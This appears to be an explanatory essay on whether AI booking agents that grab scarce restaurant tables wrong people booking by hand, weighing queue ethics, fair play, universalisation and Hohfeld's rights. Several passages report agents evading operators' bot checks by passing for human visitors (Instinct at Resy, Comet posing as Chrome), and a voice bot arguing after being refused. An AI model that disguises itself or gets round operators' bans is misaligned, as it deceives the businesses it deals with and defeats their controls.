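# Is it unfair queue-jumping to use a fast booking agent against people who book by hand?

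## How first-come-first-served booking works and what an agent changes

Restaurants, campgrounds, swimming schools and clinics often have fewer places than people who want them. Many give out places first-come-first-served, in the order that requests arrive. Online, a booking system applies this rule. The operator, meaning the business or public body that owns the places or runs the booking system, decides when places open, how many one person may take and who may use the system.

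A booking agent is software, now usually built on an AI model, that finds and books a place for a user who is not at the screen. A hand user searches and books without such software. When both want the same table, the agent's request will usually arrive first, and the hand user may be displaced, which means losing a place to someone else's booking that he or she would otherwise have had. People disagree about whether this is also queue-jumping, which means being served before people who have a better claim to be served first under the rule in force. Critics hold that the agent's user wrongs the slower users. Defenders say that using an agent is no more wrong than using a faster internet connection.

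Most of the evidence comes from restaurants, partly because two platforms handle so many of their bookings. OpenTable lists about 60,000 restaurants, and American Express's Resy expected to reach 25,000 during 2026 (Valinsky, 2026, *The restaurant reservation wars show no signs of slowing down*).

### Releases and cancellations

Someone booking by hand can get a table at a timed release, when an operator opens a batch of places for booking, usually at an announced time. Points Path's *Use AI to book restaurants that sell out in minutes* describes how sought-after restaurants typically open their tables 30, 60 or 90 days ahead at a fixed local time and fill up within minutes. A 10 a.m. release in Tokyo falls on the previous evening in New York, so people booking from abroad also have to work out when to be online.

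Someone booking by hand logs in early, waits, and reloads the page when booking opens. They read the open times, pick one, and confirm the party size and perhaps a card number. Each step takes at least a second, and other people are doing the same thing. If another person's request for that table reaches the system first, they get an error and have to pick again from the remaining times on the page, which may already be out of date.

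In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) describes going to OpenTable at noon on a Monday, just as Julius' Castle in San Francisco released its tables, and getting an error for every time slot he tried. Within about 90 seconds, a month of tables had gone. Around the same time, a diner trying to book a one-night pizza event in the city complained of having a table in checkout and seeing everything vanish within two seconds. Barmann doubts that people booking by hand did all of this. He may be right, but a fast sell-out is weak evidence of agents, because a few thousand people booking by hand at noon can clear a month of tables in roughly the time it takes one person to complete a booking.

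Unlike a release, a cancellation has no announced time. When a diner gives up a table for Friday, the system marks it as free and gives it to the next person who requests it. Someone booking by hand either finds it by chance or signs up for an alert, such as Resy's Notify, and races everyone else who received it. Luck and free time matter more here than at a release, because someone who can check a phone all day has better odds than someone on a hospital ward or a building site.

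### What the agent does instead

The agent's user writes one instruction, such as to book a table for two on any Friday in January between seven and nine. Without further input, the software signs in to the user's account and starts polling, which means repeatedly checking the booking system for a free table. When it finds a suitable one, it immediately sends a booking request with the name, party size and card details already filled in, then messages the user. It doesn't need time to read a page or weigh the options, because the user chose in advance.

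When tables are released, an agent that polls the booking site gets its request in soon after one appears. With cancellations, speed matters less than the agent's ability to keep checking while the user works or sleeps. Developers advertise both benefits. Lobster's *Restaurant Reservations*, the documentation for one personal agent, lists a "snipe" function that books automatically when a slot opens on Resy, Tock or SevenRooms. On OpenTable, the same agent can only prepare a link for the user to confirm, because OpenTable gives third parties no general programming interface for bookings. *Quenelle*, a Product Hunt entry for a little-known agent, advertises round-the-clock monitoring of hundreds of hard-to-get restaurants and faster alerts than Notify.

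Programmers were automating bookings long before AI models could. Fortune (2014) profiled one, named Hung, who first used his skills to try to get tables at Momofuku Ko, a 12-seat New York restaurant that opened in 2008 and took bookings only six days ahead. He later got into State Bird Provisions in San Francisco so often that the restaurant for a time cancelled every reservation he made. But almost nobody competing with him for tables could write code.

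That barrier has mostly gone. *The AI in the line* (Isaacs, 2026) reports that in 2026 the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* tried using an AI bot to wait for high-demand bookings and found it remarkably easy to get one as soon as it became available. Keiwan Wind, who teaches information systems at McMaster University, told Isaacs he thought the experiment was important because a person can now get such a tool by describing the task to an AI. He also said that the experiment does not prove widespread use, and that no good evidence yet shows how common agents are in bookings for campsites, swimming lessons or summer camps.

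Agents do not always get the booking first. Points Path says they are still unreliable when bookings are gone in seconds, and advises using AI for planning but doing the booking yourself. An agent can misread a page, stall at a login check or book the wrong thing. The co-owner of one New York steakhouse, quoted by Barmann, complains of AI bookings for five when only two people turn up.

### The Instinct account at Resy

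On 23 September 2026, CNN reported on an investor who wanted a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a restaurant in Manhattan's West Village. Tables there are scarce enough that resellers have charged nearly $1,000 for a party of two, as The Independent reported in 2024. The investor texted Instinct, a personal assistant made by the San Francisco startup Spear Street Technology, to get him a table instead of opening Resy, which handles the restaurant's bookings.

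Instinct sent Resy about 200 requests an hour and checked availability every 0.4 seconds when new tables opened, according to the Israeli news site ynet. Resy blocked the investor's account, and he got no table. He learned of the block only when he tried to book a different meal with his parents. Resy later reinstated him but made clear that it allows no outside bots on its system. Reports differ slightly on the date. *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026) puts the ban in August, while others put the episode in September. Nothing in these reports suggests that the investor chose or knew how often Instinct sent requests.

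At 200 requests an hour, the agent checks every 18 seconds, day and night, or 4,800 times a day. If a cancelled table appears at a random moment, the agent finds it nine seconds later on average. A person who looks once an hour finds it after half an hour on average, if it is still there. Against this single agent, the person gets to the table first about once in 400 cancellations, when the hourly look happens to fall before the agent's next check. The faster rate, 150 checks a minute, is meant for the release, when nine seconds would be far too slow.

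This traffic may not look like software to Resy's computers. Instinct runs a real browser on a computer in the cloud and signs in with the user's own password. If the site asks for a security code, Instinct texts the user for it and types it in. Fingerprint, which sells bot detection and so has an interest in the problem, points out that Instinct does not identify itself to the sites it visits. The main sign that it is software is its pace.

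People at Resy told *The Guardian* that they have had to block many accounts that used bots to try to get tables at the same restaurant, according to The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов*, a Russian summary of the British report.

### How many people use agents

Many people have installed such an agent. Muse, the personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, reached about 2.8 million installations worldwide in its first 12 days, according to a count by the research firm Apptopia reported in Globes' *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*. Instinct passed 100,000 users over the summer while still invitation-only. Its founder, Noah Shinn, says its purchases and bookings are approaching a rate of $1 billion a year, about half of it travel. In an OpenTable survey reported by ynet, 44% of Americans said they planned to use AI tools more in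 2026 to find restaurants and book tables.

By contrast, companies that take bookings report very few from agents. AI agents booked four Uber rides during the week of Halloween, while people booked 320 million by hand, according to TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*. The delivery company DoorDash, which handles billions of orders a year, counted several hundred from agents. Airbnb's chief executive called the agents' share of its bookings negligible.

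Both sets of numbers can be true. People who install an agent don't necessarily book with it, and a plan reported in a survey is even weaker evidence of a booking. Companies can also count only the agents they recognise, and Instinct presents itself as an ordinary customer, so some agent traffic may be counted as human, though nobody outside these companies can say how much. More importantly, an Uber ride is a poor guide to a hard-to-get table. Uber's finance chief says a person takes about 50 seconds to book a ride, and a passenger who takes 50 seconds instead of one still gets a car.

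Scarce tables are concentrated at certain restaurants, and people probably use agents most at those restaurants. Resale gives a hint of this pattern. Resy's chief executive said that it affects fewer than 2% of the restaurants on the platform but hits those hard, as reported in Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*. Agents could make almost none of the country's bookings and still take most of the Friday tables at a few dozen restaurants, though a low national share doesn't show that they do.

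Some of the growth will come through authorised channels, which the operator has built or approved for agents. Resy offers booking inside ChatGPT, and Instinct gained a connection to OpenTable in October 2026, according to Lebanon 24's *من شركة ناشئة إلى تقييم 10 مليارات دولار.. ما قصة إنستنت؟*.

### Five kinds of conduct

Complaints about "bots" run together several things that people do with software, and they are not equally hard to judge.

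- Acting faster at a release. The agent does what every hand user is trying to do at noon and does it sooner.
- Watching all day for cancellations. The agent keeps up a vigil that no person could, and takes a table that somebody else has given up.
- Holding several places. In January 2026 the owners of Mawn, a 28-seat Cambodian restaurant, found a woman offering to sell a reservation in a Facebook group and cancelled all 11 that she held, a case told in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Reservation scalpers are headed for Philly. Can restaurants clap back?* (2026). A person can do this by hand, though software makes it easier.
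- Getting round a limit or a check. One student made $70,000 by booking under aliases and fake phone numbers and selling the tables on, The Philadelphia Inquirer adds. Staff at the New York bar Double Chicken Please learned to look for jumbled e-mail addresses, disconnected numbers and invalid cards, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023), but their manager admitted that they often could not be sure.
- Altering another person's place, for instance by cancelling a stranger's booking or moving a name down a waiting list.

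Someone who holds 11 tables takes far more than one diner can use, and someone who invents aliases deceives the operator. Cancelling a stranger's booking takes away something the stranger already had. One can object to all of that without objecting to speed. The dispute is mainly about one person using an agent, for personal use, to act faster at a release and to watch all day for cancellations. The investor wanted one dinner and used his own account. Wind draws a similar line in Isaacs, saying that an agent that helps one person through a website may be perfectly legitimate, while a network that poses as hundreds of people to buy in bulk for one company is "very different".

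It can be hard to tell whether an agent is only being quick or is getting round the operator's checks. An agent that passes for a human visitor is only being quick if the operator doesn't mind agents, but it begins to look like evasion if the operator has a check meant to keep them out.

### Twenty tables and 400 people

Suppose a restaurant releases 20 tables at noon, with a limit of one per person, and 400 people try to book one by hand. If their requests arrive in random order, each person has a 20 in 400, or 5%, chance of getting a table.

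This example assumes that *k* of the 400 people competing for the 20 tables use agents, and that agents always come first. If *k* is 20 or less, every agent user gets a table, and each person booking by hand has a (20 − *k*) / (400 − *k*) chance of getting one of the rest. If *k* is more than 20, each agent user has a 20 / *k* chance, and the people booking by hand get no tables.

| People with agents | Chance for each agent user | Chance for each hand user |
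|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5% |
| 1 | 100% | 4.76% |
| 10 | 100% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 20% | 0 |
| 400 | 5% | – |

The rows between none and 400 describe partial adoption, when some users have booking agents and others do not. The restaurant seats 20 parties in every row, and the rows differ only in which parties get tables.

If one person uses an agent, their chance of getting a table rises from 5% to 100%. The other 399 people each lose less than a quarter of a percentage point, and none of them could find out whether they would otherwise have had the table. With ten agents, the chance for someone booking by hand roughly halves. With 20, it falls to zero, though 95% of the people who want a table still have no agent. Each additional agent then reduces only the chances of the other agent users. When all 400 people have one, everyone is back at 5%, but with the added expense and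 trouble of running an agent.

Both assumptions are simplifications. People booking by hand don't arrive in random order, because those with a fast connection or a free lunch hour already have an advantage. Agents also sometimes fail or get their users blocked. But even if a lone agent comes first only half the time and otherwise lands at a random point in the order, its user's chance of getting a booking drops only from 100% to 52.5%, which is still more than ten times the chance of anyone booking by hand.

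## The case that it wrongs slower users

In the 20-table example, one agent lowers the chance of getting a table by just under a quarter of a percentage point for each of the 399 people who book by hand. People lose tables every day without being wronged, because somebody else looked a minute earlier, so a critic of agents has to explain what makes this loss different. The philosophers whose work is most relevant wrote about checkout lines, kidney transplants and polluted lakes, so some of the inferences from their cases to a restaurant's release of tables are not their own.

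### Cutting in line

The simplest charge is queue-jumping. Step by step, it runs like this:

1. Where a sufficiently just system serves people in order of arrival, everyone who uses it has a duty not to cut in front of the others.
2. A timed release is a system of this kind.
3. A person who sends an agent cuts in front of people who book by hand.
4. That person therefore wrongs them.

John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, defend the first premise, but they begin by denying that waiting has any moral weight of its own. They consider a possible counterexample. You are at a checkout with a full cart that will take five minutes, and the shopper behind you has two items that will take one. If you go first, you finish after five minutes and she finishes after six. If she goes first, she finishes after one minute and you finish after six. Letting her go first saves four minutes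 in total, yet most people would be outraged if she simply stepped in front of them. Their outrage might seem to show that whoever arrives first has a right to go first.

John and Millum think there is no such right. The closest theory of one is John Locke's account of property, which says people can come to own unowned things by working on them if they leave enough, and as good, for others. Taking a scarce good leaves someone else without it, so Locke's account doesn't support such a right. People's feelings about order also follow local custom. In most of Britain, boarding a bus ahead of someone who reached the stop earlier is a serious breach of manners, while in many parts of the United States nobody keeps track. A shopper with two items who uses an express checkout also gets out ahead of someone who arrived before her, but nobody resents her because the shop's accepted rules allow it.

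In another example, a government announces that it will hand out a scarce supply of the flu drug Tamiflu, and that a commission will settle the criteria by the end of the week. Frightened people immediately start lining up outside the building, though nobody in charge has set up a line. John and Millum doubt that these people have forced the government to serve them in order, or even to take their waiting into account.

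Cutting is still wrong, on their account, because it breaks a duty of fairness to people who follow a shared rule. At a ticket machine, everyone in line gives up the freedom to walk straight to the front, and in return they get their tickets with less pushing and delay than a crowd would. Someone who slips in as the previous customer leaves has no crowd to push through because the others are waiting in line, and he makes all of them wait longer. He wrongs them even if the attempt fails. An operator that announces a rule for handing out goods has a related duty, because it has made a commitment to the people who rely on that rule.

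The philosopher Johann Go argues that queues help determine what people owe each other, partly because they express people's equality. Go also rejects the objection that queues add nothing to other moral principles. Even if Go is right, no one can take a person's place in a queue unless that person already has one.

If waiting doesn't in itself strengthen a person's claim, an operator needs some other reason to serve people in order of arrival. John and Millum's main reason is efficiency. An operator can serve the first person who turns up without collecting everyone's names and comparing their claims. People form lines without instructions, and they can see how long a line is before they join it. Effort also roughly shows how much people want something, as when the keenest football fans camp outside a box office. When many agents compete for newly released tables, booking is still fast,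 since the tables go within seconds, but the other advantages shrink. Someone booking by hand cannot see that 20 agents will get there first, and texting an agent takes so little effort that it shows almost nothing about how much the sender wants the dinner.

Their argument from equality is that serving people in order makes their waits more equal. Suppose six patients need kidneys, with two joining the list each day and one kidney arriving each day. Serving them in order produces waits of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If the third and fifth patients swap kidneys, the average wait is still a day and a half, but the waits spread out to 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 days. The argument does not carry over to a release of tables, because people who miss out do not get the next table in turn. Twenty of the 400 parties get a table, whatever the order of their requests.

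The third premise is the weak one, because it is hard to say what place someone booking by hand holds. Before noon nobody has sent a request, so nobody is ahead of anyone else. Someone who has had the page open since 11.30 is like the people outside the Tamiflu building, who started waiting before anyone had agreed that waiting would count. An agent whose request arrives first at noon has not overtaken any earlier request, unlike the person at the ticket machine, who walks past people already standing there.

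A critic could answer that the queue began sooner. John and Millum accept that there is no natural fact about when a queue starts. In an intensive care unit, "first" could mean the first person to fall ill, to reach the hospital or to get a diagnosis. They also say that an unbiased queue should put people in the order in which they decided to join. Their model is a hospital ward where patients press a button to call a nurse. By that standard, someone who books by hand and decided in October to book a birthday dinner has a complaint when she loses the table to the agent of someone who decided to book at 11.50.

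But the standard can just as easily favour the agent's user, who may have given the instruction weeks ago, while the person booking by hand remembered the release at 11.59. Nobody at the restaurant knows who decided first. John and Millum also leave the choice of a starting point to whoever distributes the goods, and a restaurant that counts requests from noon has made that choice. If the operator instead let people into an online waiting room before noon and served them in order of arrival, they would hold places, and an agent that bypassed them would be jumping the queue. Likewise, people on a numbered waiting list for cancellations hold places, but people who all receive an alert at the same time do not.

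The critic can also reply that the duty is to follow the system's rules, which can cover more than the order in which people are served. Resy bans outside bots, so someone who uses one may breach that duty without overtaking anybody. This is a serious charge, but it depends on what the operator has forbidden and how far its rule binds people, and it does not apply at a restaurant that has no objection to agents.

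John and Millum recognise that an advantage can be unfair without anyone cutting in line. Very rich patients in the United States can increase their chances of a match by joining transplant waiting lists in several places at once, which John and Millum describe as gaming the system. They recommend better oversight by the people who run the lists, but they do not say that a patient who joins two lists has broken a duty to the other patients on them. So at an ordinary release of tables, the charge of queue-jumping fails unless the operator has given people places in advance or has banned agents.

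### Fair play

The duty not to cut in line is one application of a broader principle, which can support a complaint even if nobody holds a place. Cullity, in *The Free Rider Problem*, traces this principle to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote in 1955 that people who limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. In 1971 John Rawls added the conditions that the institution must be just and that the person must have accepted its benefits voluntarily or taken advantage of the opportunities it offers.

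When a restaurant releases tables, some of the people who book by hand could have sent an agent. Their restraint makes an agent so valuable, because an agent gives its user no advantage once everyone has one. The argument is that the agent's user has chosen to take part and gains from the others' restraint, so he owes them the same restraint. If he sends the agent anyway, he takes a privilege that is worth having only because the others do not take it. Cullity explains that free riding can be unfair in this way even when it harms nobody, as when one person uses a public good without paying and leaves just as much for everyone else. People who book by hand also have a loss to complain of, because tables run out.

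Robert Nozick objected to the idea that citizens must obey the state because they benefit from it. He argued that people cannot create debts by handing out benefits that nobody asked for. He imagines a gang that throws books into people's houses and then demands payment, and neighbours who set up a public-address system to entertain the area and expect everyone to take a turn as disc jockey. Some of his critics think an unrequested benefit can create a duty if it is important enough and can't be provided to some people without reaching everyone, such as a fence that protects a whole village from tigers.

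A booking system does not raise this difficulty, because nobody has to try for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib and, as John and Millum point out, anyone can refuse the benefits of a queue by not joining it. Rawls's wording covers the agent's user even if he says that he chose the restaurant but never asked the other diners to be slow, because he is taking advantage of an opportunity that their slowness provides.

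It is much less clear that people who book by hand are restraining themselves. A woman who has Instinct on her phone but opens Resy herself because she thinks agents spoil the release is giving something up. But people who have never heard of booking agents, can't afford one or can't get one to work click at human speed because they have no alternative.

In *Kantian Free Riding*, Wieland (2024) describes two flats, each shared by three people who want it clean. In each flat, two of them clean and the third refuses. The two who clean in the first flat would rather not, while those in the second enjoy cleaning as exercise. The philosopher Isabella Trifan holds that the third flatmate is unfair only in the first flat, where the others share his wish to avoid the work but don't act on it. The woman who leaves Instinct unused is like the cleaners in the first flat if she would prefer to use it.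 Someone who books by hand and enjoys the noon scramble is closer to the cleaners in the second.

Critics can reply that more and more people can choose whether to use an agent. When Hung wrote software to try to book Momofuku Ko, almost none of his rivals could have done the same, so he was not exploiting their restraint. By late 2026 millions of people had installed an assistant, and many who still book by hand could use one but don't. Some of them hold back from habit or distrust, and no one can tell from their bookings who is doing so out of fairness. Still, the argument is stronger now than it was in 2008. It would weaken again if nearly everyone had an agent, because few people would be holding back.

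Hart and Rawls are also both writing about people who restrain themselves under shared rules. A diner who privately decides to book by hand does not oblige anyone else to do the same. The fair-play argument is strongest when the restaurant bans agents and people who would like to use one comply. Someone who uses an agent anyway has no good answer to it. If the restaurant welcomes agents, people who book by hand are not following a shared rule.

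This argument applies to people who could have used an agent and chose not to, but not to people who never had the choice, even though the second group seems to have more to complain about. Their complaint is about unequal access, and it would be just as strong if everyone who could use an agent did.

### If everyone did it

Another way to show that the agent's user claims a special privilege is to imagine everyone doing the same. Wieland describes a version of this test from Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant. A plan, stated as a purpose and a means, passes if it would still work when everyone with that purpose used that means. Borrowing money by falsely promising to repay it fails, because if everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and nobody could get money by making one. The liar makes an exception of himself because his plan depends on other people's honesty.

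The agent's user might describe his plan as using an agent to get a table ahead of other people. If everyone at the release did that, nobody would be ahead. A defender can object that the user really just wants a table, and that universal use wouldn't defeat this purpose, since 20 parties would still eat and everyone would have the same chance as before agents existed. The critic can fairly answer that nobody would bother to run an agent for the same 5% chance they had by hand, so being faster than the others is part of the plan.

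A more serious difficulty is that many harmless plans also work only because other people act differently. In the standard example, someone plays tennis on Sunday morning to avoid waiting for a court. Wieland credits the example to T. M. Scanlon, citing Barbara Herman's *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993). The courts would be full if everyone did the same, but the player does nothing wrong by playing while the neighbours are doing other things. Herman gives similar cases, such as going to the cinema at six because the crowds come at eight. McCarty's *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) gives the example of withdrawing all one's savings on a set date. This is harmless too, although a bank could hardly cope if every customer chose that date. So depending on others to act differently cannot be enough to make a plan wrong.

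The neighbours do not want the court on Sunday morning, whereas everyone at the release wants a table at noon. Wieland bases his own solution on a similar difference. He asks whether the person would act differently if other people's preferences were different. A tennis player passes this test if he would pick another time when too many others wanted Sunday, but fails if he would insist on Sunday regardless. The agent's user seems to fail, because he tells the software to take any Friday table between seven and nine, however many others want it, and he would hardly need an agent for a table that nobody else wanted. He can't justify the plan by adding that he will use an agent only while few others do. Herman warned that the same kind of condition would excuse a slaveholder who promised to keep slaves only as long as nobody enslaved him.

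But people who book by hand fail this test too. A person who clicks on the last table at noon also wants it regardless of how many others do. Wieland sees this problem and, following McCarty, treats competitions separately. Everyone can follow a plan to run as hard as possible in order to finish first, even though a plan to win a prize by finishing first cannot work for everyone. Similarly, people may apply for a job they want even though they know others want it as much. If trying for a table is a competition, then "I will send my request as fast as I can" is a plan that everyone can follow, with or without an agent.

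The critic's best reply is that running as hard as possible does not include taking a taxi to the finish. That seems right, but taking the taxi is wrong because a foot race has a rule about how people may reach the finish. The universalisation test can't provide such a rule for a booking release, so on this version it shows that the agent's user acts wrongly only if something else has already shown that agents are not allowed.

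Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, offers a version that relies less on how people describe their plans. He thinks the question exposes one kind of unfairness, making an exception of oneself. People do this when they act in a way that would lead to disaster, or the loss of an important public good, if everyone in the same circumstances did the same. His closest example is a village where people fish with small nets to catch just enough for themselves. One of them could use a trawler and a large net without harming the stock, but if everyone did so the fish would run out. Salomon thinks the others could fairly ask why this fisher should be the one to have the trawler. He also thinks other considerations can outweigh unfairness, for instance if the fisher spends the extra income on the community, and he is unsure whether using the trawler would be permissible.

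A fast agent among people booking by hand looks a lot like a trawler among boats with small nets. The comparison weakens when everyone upgrades, because trawlers would use up the fish, while the restaurant would still seat 20 parties. But an ordinary person could no longer get a newly released table with just a browser and a few free minutes. One could call that access a modest public good. The operator would also have to pay for enough computing capacity to handle the agents' traffic or find a way to block it. At the rate reported for Instinct, one check every 0.4 seconds, 400 agents would send 1,000 requests a second for a single restaurant's tables.

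Salomon refines the test in answer to the philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, who point out that a farmer may become a dentist even though everyone would starve if all farmers did. He replies that her neighbours have no complaint if they love farming, but if they are all desperate to leave too, they can ask why she should be the one to go. People who book by hand can ask the agent's user the same question if they would like an agent too but are holding back. This makes the argument similar to the one from fair play, which is also strongest for people who are holding back.

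### A small loss for many people

Critics can also object to the total harm, apart from whether it is fair. In the 20-table example, the small losses of the 399 hand users add up to 0.95 of a table. They argue that a loss of that size still matters when many people share it, and that a person who imposes it on others for his own convenience wrongs them.

Derek Parfit defended the first part of this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he argued that it is a mistake to ignore the effects of an act because they are very small. He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that very slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause severe pain. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody noticeably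 by itself.

A critic of agents has an easier case than Parfit's in one respect, because one person ends up bearing the whole loss. The loss is spread thinly only before the release, when nobody knows who will bear it. In 95 releases out of 100, the agent's user would have missed out booking by hand, and the agent displaces whoever would have got the twentieth table, who loses a whole dinner.

Parfit's point about sets of acts matters more once agents are common. Suppose that 100 of the 400 people use one. If one of them stops, the other 99 agents still take all 20 tables. A hand user would get a table only if at least 81 of the 100 stopped. So each agent user can truthfully say that their own agent makes no difference to people who book by hand. But together they leave the 300 hand users without the 15 tables they could have expected if everyone had booked by hand. On Parfit's view, this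 shared effect can count against each agent user.

The argument implies that too many acts are wrong. Cullity notes that most innocent acts carry some small expected harm to others, so a small expected harm can't be enough to make an act wrong. Competing for a table is an example. If another 100 people joined the original 400 booking by hand, each person's chance would fall from 5% to 4%. That drop is about four times what a hand user loses to one agent, yet nobody would think the newcomers had wronged the original 400.

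A critic can point out that the agent's user takes 0.95 of a table from the others, while each newcomer takes only 0.04. But this difference isn't specific to agents, because a practised hand user who gets a table at every release also takes 0.95. The others lose exactly what the person who gets the table gains, so the total benefit falls only if the person who missed out wanted the dinner more. Someone who set an alarm and sat at a screen may well have wanted it more than someone who sent a text, but the person who sent the text may have been a nurse on shift who couldn't be online at noon.

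It is also doubtful that losing a chance is a wrong in itself. The operator never promised anyone a 5% chance. That figure depended on how many people turned up, and people booking by hand had no claim to keep it. But they can still object to how someone reduced it. A person who rigs a raffle wrongs the other ticket holders, even though each loses only a small chance of winning. The rigging makes it a wrong, and the size of the lost chance and the value of the prize affect how serious it is.

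Adding up the losses therefore can't show by itself that the agent's user did wrong. But if the booking was unfair or broke a rule, the size of the losses affects how much that wrong matters. A person who misses a restaurant table loses at most a dinner. A child who misses the only swimming class within reach, or a patient who misses the last clinic appointment of the week, loses much more, even though the fraction of a place lost is the same.

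## The case that it is permissible use of a tool

A defender of booking agents can agree that some people miss out on a dinner, a campsite or a swimming class because someone else's software was quicker. The defender argues that those people had no right to the place, and no right to require others to book at human speed.

### A liberty and a claim

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld thought that lawyers confuse themselves by using the word "right" for several different things. *Hohfeld on Rights*, an extract from his *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (1919), separates a privilege, for which his closest synonym is "liberty", from a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, a person has a liberty to do something if and only if she has no duty not to do it, and a claim that someone else do something if and only if that other person owes her a duty to do it.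 Anyone has a liberty to pick up a shell on a beach or sit in an empty cinema seat. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes them to her.

In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they don't promise not to interfere. If he eats it, he violates nobody's rights. If one of the owners holds the dish so tightly that he gets nothing, that doesn't violate his rights either, because his liberty to eat the salad doesn't give anyone a duty to let him.

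At a timed release, the argument runs like this:

1. Before noon the tables belong to the restaurant, and no diner has a claim to one.
2. When the restaurant opens booking, everyone has a liberty to ask for a table.
3. One person's liberty to ask puts no duty on the others to ask slowly.
4. Someone whose agent asks first therefore violates no right of the people who book by hand.

The third step is easy to miss. Hohfeld pointed out that Lord Lindley, an eminent British judge, missed it in *Quinn v. Leathem*. Lindley inferred from a man's liberty to deal with anyone willing to deal with him that everyone else had a general duty not to prevent it. Hohfeld called this a non sequitur. A diner makes the same inference if she says that she had as much right to the table as the man with the agent, and concludes that he wronged her. She had the same liberty to book the table as he did, and she used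 it, but he booked first.

But the best objection also comes from Hohfeld, who writes that whether a liberty should come with claims against other people is "ultimately a question of justice and policy". His distinction therefore shows only that being free to compete with fast rivals doesn't by itself give someone a claim against them. People who book by hand could still have such a claim, and competitors often have similar ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a chess player's right that his opponent not distract him. This right limits how the opponent may play, even though neither player has a claim to win.

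The defender can reply that the chess player's claim comes from the rules and point of the game, and that the critic has to find a comparable source for a claim at a booking release. An agent resembles a player who distracts his opponent if it sends so many requests that other people's pages stop loading, because they then can't try to book at all, but not if it sends a single quick request. This is a good answer to a charge of interference, but it doesn't rule out a claim based on fairness. The argument from fair play supports such a claim at restaurants that ban agents and where other diners comply.

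The same reasoning gives the agent's user very little protection. He is free to send his agent, but nobody has a duty to let it succeed, so Resy could block the investor's account without violating his rights, unless it had promised otherwise. Hohfeld also points out that a man who contracts with one neighbour never to eat his own salad has no duty to the others not to eat it. In the same way, a diner who accepts terms that forbid bots owes a duty to Resy, but showing that he also owes it to other diners takes a further argument.

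### Competition without wrong

Hohfeld leaves open whether competitors ought to have claims against each other. John Stuart Mill argued that, for the most part, they shouldn't.

In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that harm to others can justify society's interference, but doesn't always. Someone pursuing a legitimate aim often causes others loss, or "intercepts a good which they had a reasonable hope of obtaining". Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from the wasted effort and disappointment of everyone who fails. Mill holds that the disappointed have no legal or moral right to be spared this, because it is better for people in general if such consequences don't deter anyone from pursuing their aims. He makes an exception for success by fraud, treachery or force.

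That describes a release of tables rather well. The woman at her screen at noon could reasonably hope to get a table, and the agent's user took it before she could.

Mill's reason for allowing competition fits restaurant booking less well than his description of it does. Competition for professions and examinations tends to select better doctors and civil servants, which benefits even the people who lose, but booking a table faster doesn't improve the dinner. The examination is also an awkward example for defenders of booking agents, because examiners restrict the tools that candidates may use. A candidate who passes by using a phone in the hall displaces someone else by cheating. Mill defends people who win by acceptable means, but apart from his three exceptions he gives little help in deciding which means are acceptable.

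A defender can answer that the general interest covers more than who wins. If each of the 400 people spends 15 minutes logging in early and waiting, they spend 100 hours in total on 20 tables, or five hours per table. Agents would save nearly all of that time. Mill also remarks that such clashes of interest often come from "bad social institutions", and giving valuable tables to whoever clicks fastest may be one. The disappointed diner would then have a better complaint against the restaurant than against another diner. The point about time is strong, but the saving comes from not having to be there, and software could provide that without booking faster than everyone else.

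### An agent that passes for a person

Whether an agent falls under Mill's exceptions for force and fraud depends on how it behaves. An agent that overloads a booking site comes closest to using force. Fraud is harder to judge because many agents look like people to the sites they use.

Booking under a false identity is easy to judge. *No Reservations*, by Hasnain, quotes a New Yorker article about Alex Eisler, a Brown University student who regularly books tables with fake phone numbers and email addresses. He also puts on accents when he calls the Polo Bar, because the staff sometimes recognise his voice.

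The investor who used Instinct had his own account, so at most Resy's computers wrongly treated the clicks as a person's.

In a letter to Perplexity, which makes an AI browser called Comet, Amazon (2025) accused the company of deliberately evading its attempts to identify Comet's agent. In a later lawsuit, Amazon says that Comet identifies itself as Google Chrome and so "covertly poses as a human customer". Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* replies that browsers have long identified themselves using one another's names, because many sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Even Chrome's identifying text includes the names of Mozilla and Safari. That explains why a new browser would call itself Chrome, but it is a weaker excuse once a site has asked agents to identify themselves, as Amazon says it did.

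aicentral's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity Over AI Shopping Assistant* reports Perplexity's view that an assistant must be indistinguishable from its user, because it works with the user's credentials and only at the user's request. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quotes Amazon's comparison with delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal with restaurants and airlines as known businesses. A closer comparison for a dinner booking is a secretary who reserves a table in her employer's name. She doesn't usually say that she is a secretary, and restaurants don't feel cheated when they find out. But if a restaurant asked, she would have to tell the truth.

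A booking agent can answer honestly when asked whether it is a bot, as one did in a call to Bouchon Racine, a London restaurant. Infostart's *Máris kiborították a randalírozó AI-ügynökök az éttermeseket* (2026) relays a Guardian report in which the co-owner, Dave Strauss, took a call from a very realistic voice, felt that something was off and asked whether it was a bot. It told him that it was an AI booking process. In Infostart's account, the bot argued when Strauss told it never to call again, but The Insider quotes him complaining that it wouldn't argue back. Either way, he knew he was talking to an AI before he gave away a table.

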